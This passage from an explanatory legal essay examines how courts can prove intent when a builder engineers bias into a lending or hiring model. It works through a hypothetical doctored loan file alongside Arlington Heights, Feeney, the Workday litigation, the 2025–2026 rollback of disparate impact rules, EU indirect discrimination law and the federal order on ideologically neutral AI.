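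Barocas and Selbst also found a weakness in disparate impact law that helps a builder who discriminates on purpose. An employer can defend a practice that harms one group by showing that it is related to the job and a business necessity. A model that predicts job performance will often meet that standard, since data mining is designed to find correlations with outcomes like performance. They expected the law to work better against inaccurate models than against accurate ones that rely on proxies.

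The lender has a similar defence, but its doctored model should fail when tested on the complete ledger. A cleverer builder would leave the file unaltered, search it for genuine predictors of default and choose the one that correlates best with membership of group B. That model would predict default, so a disparate impact claim might well fail. Under Title VII, business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination, so a case against an employer who did the same would depend on why the employer chose its predictor.

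Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, agrees that an employer who hides prejudice behind a model "poses no particular conceptual challenge", although proof may be difficult. She objects to the defence that a model correlates with the job, which is circular because the program chose its inputs for that correlation. She would have courts ask what the correlation means. She also reads Title VII as directly forbidding "classification bias", her term for sorting workers in ways that worsen disadvantage by race, sex or another protected trait, with or without intent. Under her approach, the lender would have to explain why a quarter of one district's loans default in its file, and the true explanation is that somebody removed most of the loans that did not default.

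Other scholars see less need for new doctrine. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) argues that current discrimination law already answers most claims about computerised decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues are also hopeful about proof, but only if companies must keep suitable records. For the lender, those would be the complete file, the scripts and the logs.

### What courts accept as evidence of intent

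Few people write down that they mean to discriminate, so US courts accept circumstantial evidence. The Supreme Court listed the main kinds in *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), after a Chicago suburb refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing. Judges should consider how heavily the decision affected one race, its historical background and the events leading up to it. They should also look for departures from normal procedure or the usual reasons for such decisions, and for anything the decision-makers said or wrote at the time. A discriminatory purpose doesn't have to be the only one or even the main one. The suburb won, partly because it had zoned the land for single-family houses since 1959 and had followed its usual procedures.

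That case was about constitutional limits on government, but courts also use the factors in cases under civil rights statutes. An investigator could apply them to the missing loans:

| Question | Suggests carelessness | Suggests intent |
|---|---|---|
| Who ordered the deletion? | The data team, during a routine clean-up | A sales manager who had never dealt with training data |
| What reason did they record? | Missing income details, noted the same day | None until the first complaint arrived |
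| Did anyone test alternatives? | Nobody looked at the effect of any filter | Someone tried five filters and kept the one that refused the most people in group B |
| Does the reason fit the other deletions? | Every loan without income details went | 3,000 loans lacked income details, but only group B's 1,200 went |

The last row may be the most useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. If 1,800 of group A's loans have the same fault but are still in the file, the recorded reason can't be the rule someone applied. An innocent explanation is still possible, such as a clean-up that began at a few branches and stopped for lack of time.

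Trying five filters on the training data is ordinary practice, so the investigator needs to know how the builder chose between them. Choosing the filter whose model best predicts repayment on the complete ledger looks honest. A spreadsheet that ranks the filters by how few people in group B their models approve is much harder to explain.

Under the federal rules on lost electronic evidence, a judge can presume that missing logs were unfavourable to the party that lost them only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. A lender that erases all its logs after 90 days, before anyone complains, may therefore face no penalty.

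### "Because of" and "in spite of"

Someone can know that a choice will harm a group without intending the harm. Massachusetts used to put qualified military veterans ahead of everyone else for many state jobs, and over 98% of its veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who kept losing jobs to veterans with lower exam scores, sued. The legislators must have known that the rule would disadvantage women, but the Supreme Court upheld it in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). The Court held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing or reaffirming a course of action at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

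Suppose the lender's analyst warned a manager that the clean-up would shut out group B, and the manager replied that restoring the records would cost $50,000. That reply alone suggests the manager acted "in spite of" the effect on group B. But if the same manager had paid $50,000 the year before to restore group A's records, cost is a poor explanation. The word "reaffirming" also matters, because intent can begin after the data is lost. Even if a computer fault lost the loan records, a manager who discovers the effect and keeps the file because it shuts out group B has acted with intent from then on.

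The distinction also applies to the language models that favoured Black names in hiring tests. Gao and colleagues suspect that later training pushed the models towards this preference. A developer who rewarded answers for avoiding racist stereotypes and overcorrected hasn't obviously acted because of the harm to white applicants. An email setting a target for how often the model should prefer Black candidates would be stronger evidence of intent.

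### How a claim without intent can uncover intent

Rejected applicants seldom have emails that show intent before they sue. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, partly because they help uncover disguised hostility that a claim of intentional discrimination would miss. The Court also required plaintiffs to identify the policy that causes a disparity, so a statistical gap alone is not enough.

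If the lender's missing loans were mortgages, the refused borrowers could point to its model as that policy. The lender would reply that a quarter of group B defaults. To check this, the borrowers' expert would ask for the training file and the ledger, and could discover the deletion before anyone had alleged a motive. A borrower who has to allege intent from the start may never get those records, because a judge can dismiss the case before the lender hands over any documents.

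### The Workday case

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, a company that sells recruitment software. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools, got none of them, and sometimes received rejections in the middle of the night. He blames biased training data, among other things.

In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about its tools' effects, but Lin replied that knowing was not enough. She let the disparate impact claims continue and said Mobley could ask to restore the others if the exchange of evidence revealed intent.

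The same order deals with a case very close to engineered bias. At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers who buy it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor weren't liable either, apparently nobody would be. Lin ruled that a vendor can be liable as the employer's agent when the employer has handed it a traditional hiring function, such as rejecting candidates. A company that sells a spreadsheet program would not count as an agent.

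The evidence has been harder to get. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, describe a ruling of May 29, 2026 that let Workday withhold its own bias tests. Attorney-client privilege covered the tests because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data for them in order to give legal advice. A builder who tested alternatives through its lawyers might also be able to keep the results private. Workday did have to hand over reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools and the reports bear on what it knew. Under *Feeney*, though, knowledge alone does not prove intent.

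On June 22, 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed, even for applicants who live outside California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she relied on allegations that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also kept a disability claim alleging that the software uses medical leave and patterns of treatment as proxies for disability. She dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim because the plaintiff hadn't obtained permission to add it, so the dismissal didn't decide whether the claim was true.

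The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants. On November 10, Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of them. Workday also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. Most applications end that way with or without AI, so this comparison could easily miss a moderate difference in rates. But Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation, which would be a serious gap unless other evidence fills it.

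Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate, and the company told HR Dive that the claims are false and that its customers control their own hiring.

### Disparate impact law in December 2026

The Workday plaintiffs are relying on disparate impact, a doctrine the federal government is trying to abandon. Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement* reports that President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The Leadership Conference's *Trump’s Executive Order* adds that he told the agencies to give such cases low priority and to seek to end court orders already won under the doctrine.

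In December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which bars race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. It did not ask for public comment first. The Interior Department followed on May 22, 2026, according to congress.wiki (2026), and the health department on July 24, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already stopped private citizens from suing over disparate impact under Title VI, so the new rules mainly limit the government's own enforcement.

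An executive order generally can't change the law, as Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind* points out. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so job applicants can still sue. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its disparate impact regulations (NAA, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026), but it can't overrule *Inclusive Communities*.

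Applicants for ordinary credit have less protection. A lawsuit filed in May challenges the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule against disparate impact claims, but Consumer Finance Monitor notes that the plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, and the two sides will be exchanging arguments until January 12, 2027. Masking remains illegal, since a lender still breaks the law by using a neutral criterion as a proxy with discriminatory intent (Orrick, 2026). The rule doesn't affect the Fair Housing Act or state law, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), so someone refused a mortgage has more options than someone refused a credit card.

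Some states are moving the other way. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, employment and other areas (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Connecticut employers have been unable to use AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

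Massachusetts has already used state law against a lender's model. In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the state's attorney general. Among other things, the model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the attorney general said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The state didn't have to prove that anyone at Earnest wanted this result.

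### European law on indirect discrimination

In the European Union, a rule that looks neutral but puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the company can show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. Nobody has to prove intent. The EU's ban on race discrimination covers services such as loans as well as jobs, but its general ban on age discrimination covers only employment, so protection against age bias in lending depends more on national law.

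In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's highest court considered a district much like the lender's. A Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma neighbourhood, too high for customers to read, but no higher than 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said it was preventing tampering. The court left the final decision to a Bulgarian judge but said the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons related to ethnic origin. Otherwise, it could still be indirect discrimination. The judge could also consider that the company had called the tampering common knowledge instead of producing evidence of it.

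European law also makes it easier to bring a case against a secretive company. Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the company has to prove that there was none. In *Danfoss* (1989), employees couldn't understand their pay system, and the court held that the employer had to prove it wasn't discriminatory if women earned less on average across a fairly large number of employees. By analogy, group B's borrowers might need only the approval figures and the lender's refusal to explain its model. They would still need to get those figures, and a court could rule in their favour without finding out why the loans disappeared.

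### A ban on deliberate ideological bias

The rules for AI models that the US government buys depend on intent. Trump's order of July 23, 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily find out about them.

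A chatbot company that secretly selected training conversations to favour one politician would break this rule. A company whose model picked up the same preference by accident would not have encoded it intentionally, although the model might still fail the requirement to be truthful. A company that discloses its slant may also comply. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent deception, but the order therefore doesn't guarantee neutral answers.

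Agencies check compliance mainly through contracts and paperwork. Under the order, developers can show neutrality by disclosing standing instructions, specifications, test results or similar documents, and officials should avoid demanding a model's parameters where practicable. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to ask for documents such as usage policies and descriptions of the model, as well as a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies can request more detail about training and testing. A developer that breaks the terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model.

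These documents could expose a slant in a chatbot's standing instructions, but probably not one created by training on 5,000 innocent-looking conversations that the developer had selected for their combined effect. Users' reports could show that the chatbot favours a politician, but an agency would still need internal records to prove that the developer intended this. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so critics can reasonably worry that developers will adjust their models to please the government and call the result neutral.

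### Whether liability should depend on intent

People who want to require proof of intent argue that a company should answer for what it does, not for differences it didn't create. The Justice Department defended its new rule by saying it would judge recipients of federal money "on their actual conduct, not on statistical outcomes". For example, an honest lender may find that one group defaults more often, for reasons that long predate the loan applications.

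Liability for outcomes can also push companies to treat people differently by race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because almost no Black candidates scored high enough, and it feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. A lender that gives group B's repaid loans extra weight to close a gap might face the same accusation. Barocas and Selbst acknowledge that correcting a model's results afterwards is legally and politically disputed.

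The main argument against requiring proof of intent is that a refused borrower loses the same loan whether the analyst was malicious or careless. A rule based only on intent also gives companies a reason not to test their models, because test results can become evidence of what they knew. And if most bias in trained models is accidental, as Barocas and Selbst believe, an intent requirement leaves most of the people harmed by that bias without a remedy.

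Intent is harder still to prove when bias is engineered, because the builder controls most of the evidence. The better the builder hides that evidence, the less likely a court is to find liability. Dropping the intent requirement helps victims of the doctored loan file, since they can challenge the model as inaccurate. It helps less when the builder picked an accurate proxy for a bad reason, because the company can defend the proxy as necessary.

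Title VII allows claims based on disparate impact as well as claims based on intent. Workers who prove only disparate impact can win back pay and a change in the practice, but compensatory and punitive damages require proof of intent. This suits engineered bias fairly well, because victims can use evidence of the harm's effects to stop it without first obtaining the records needed to prove intent, which may take years.
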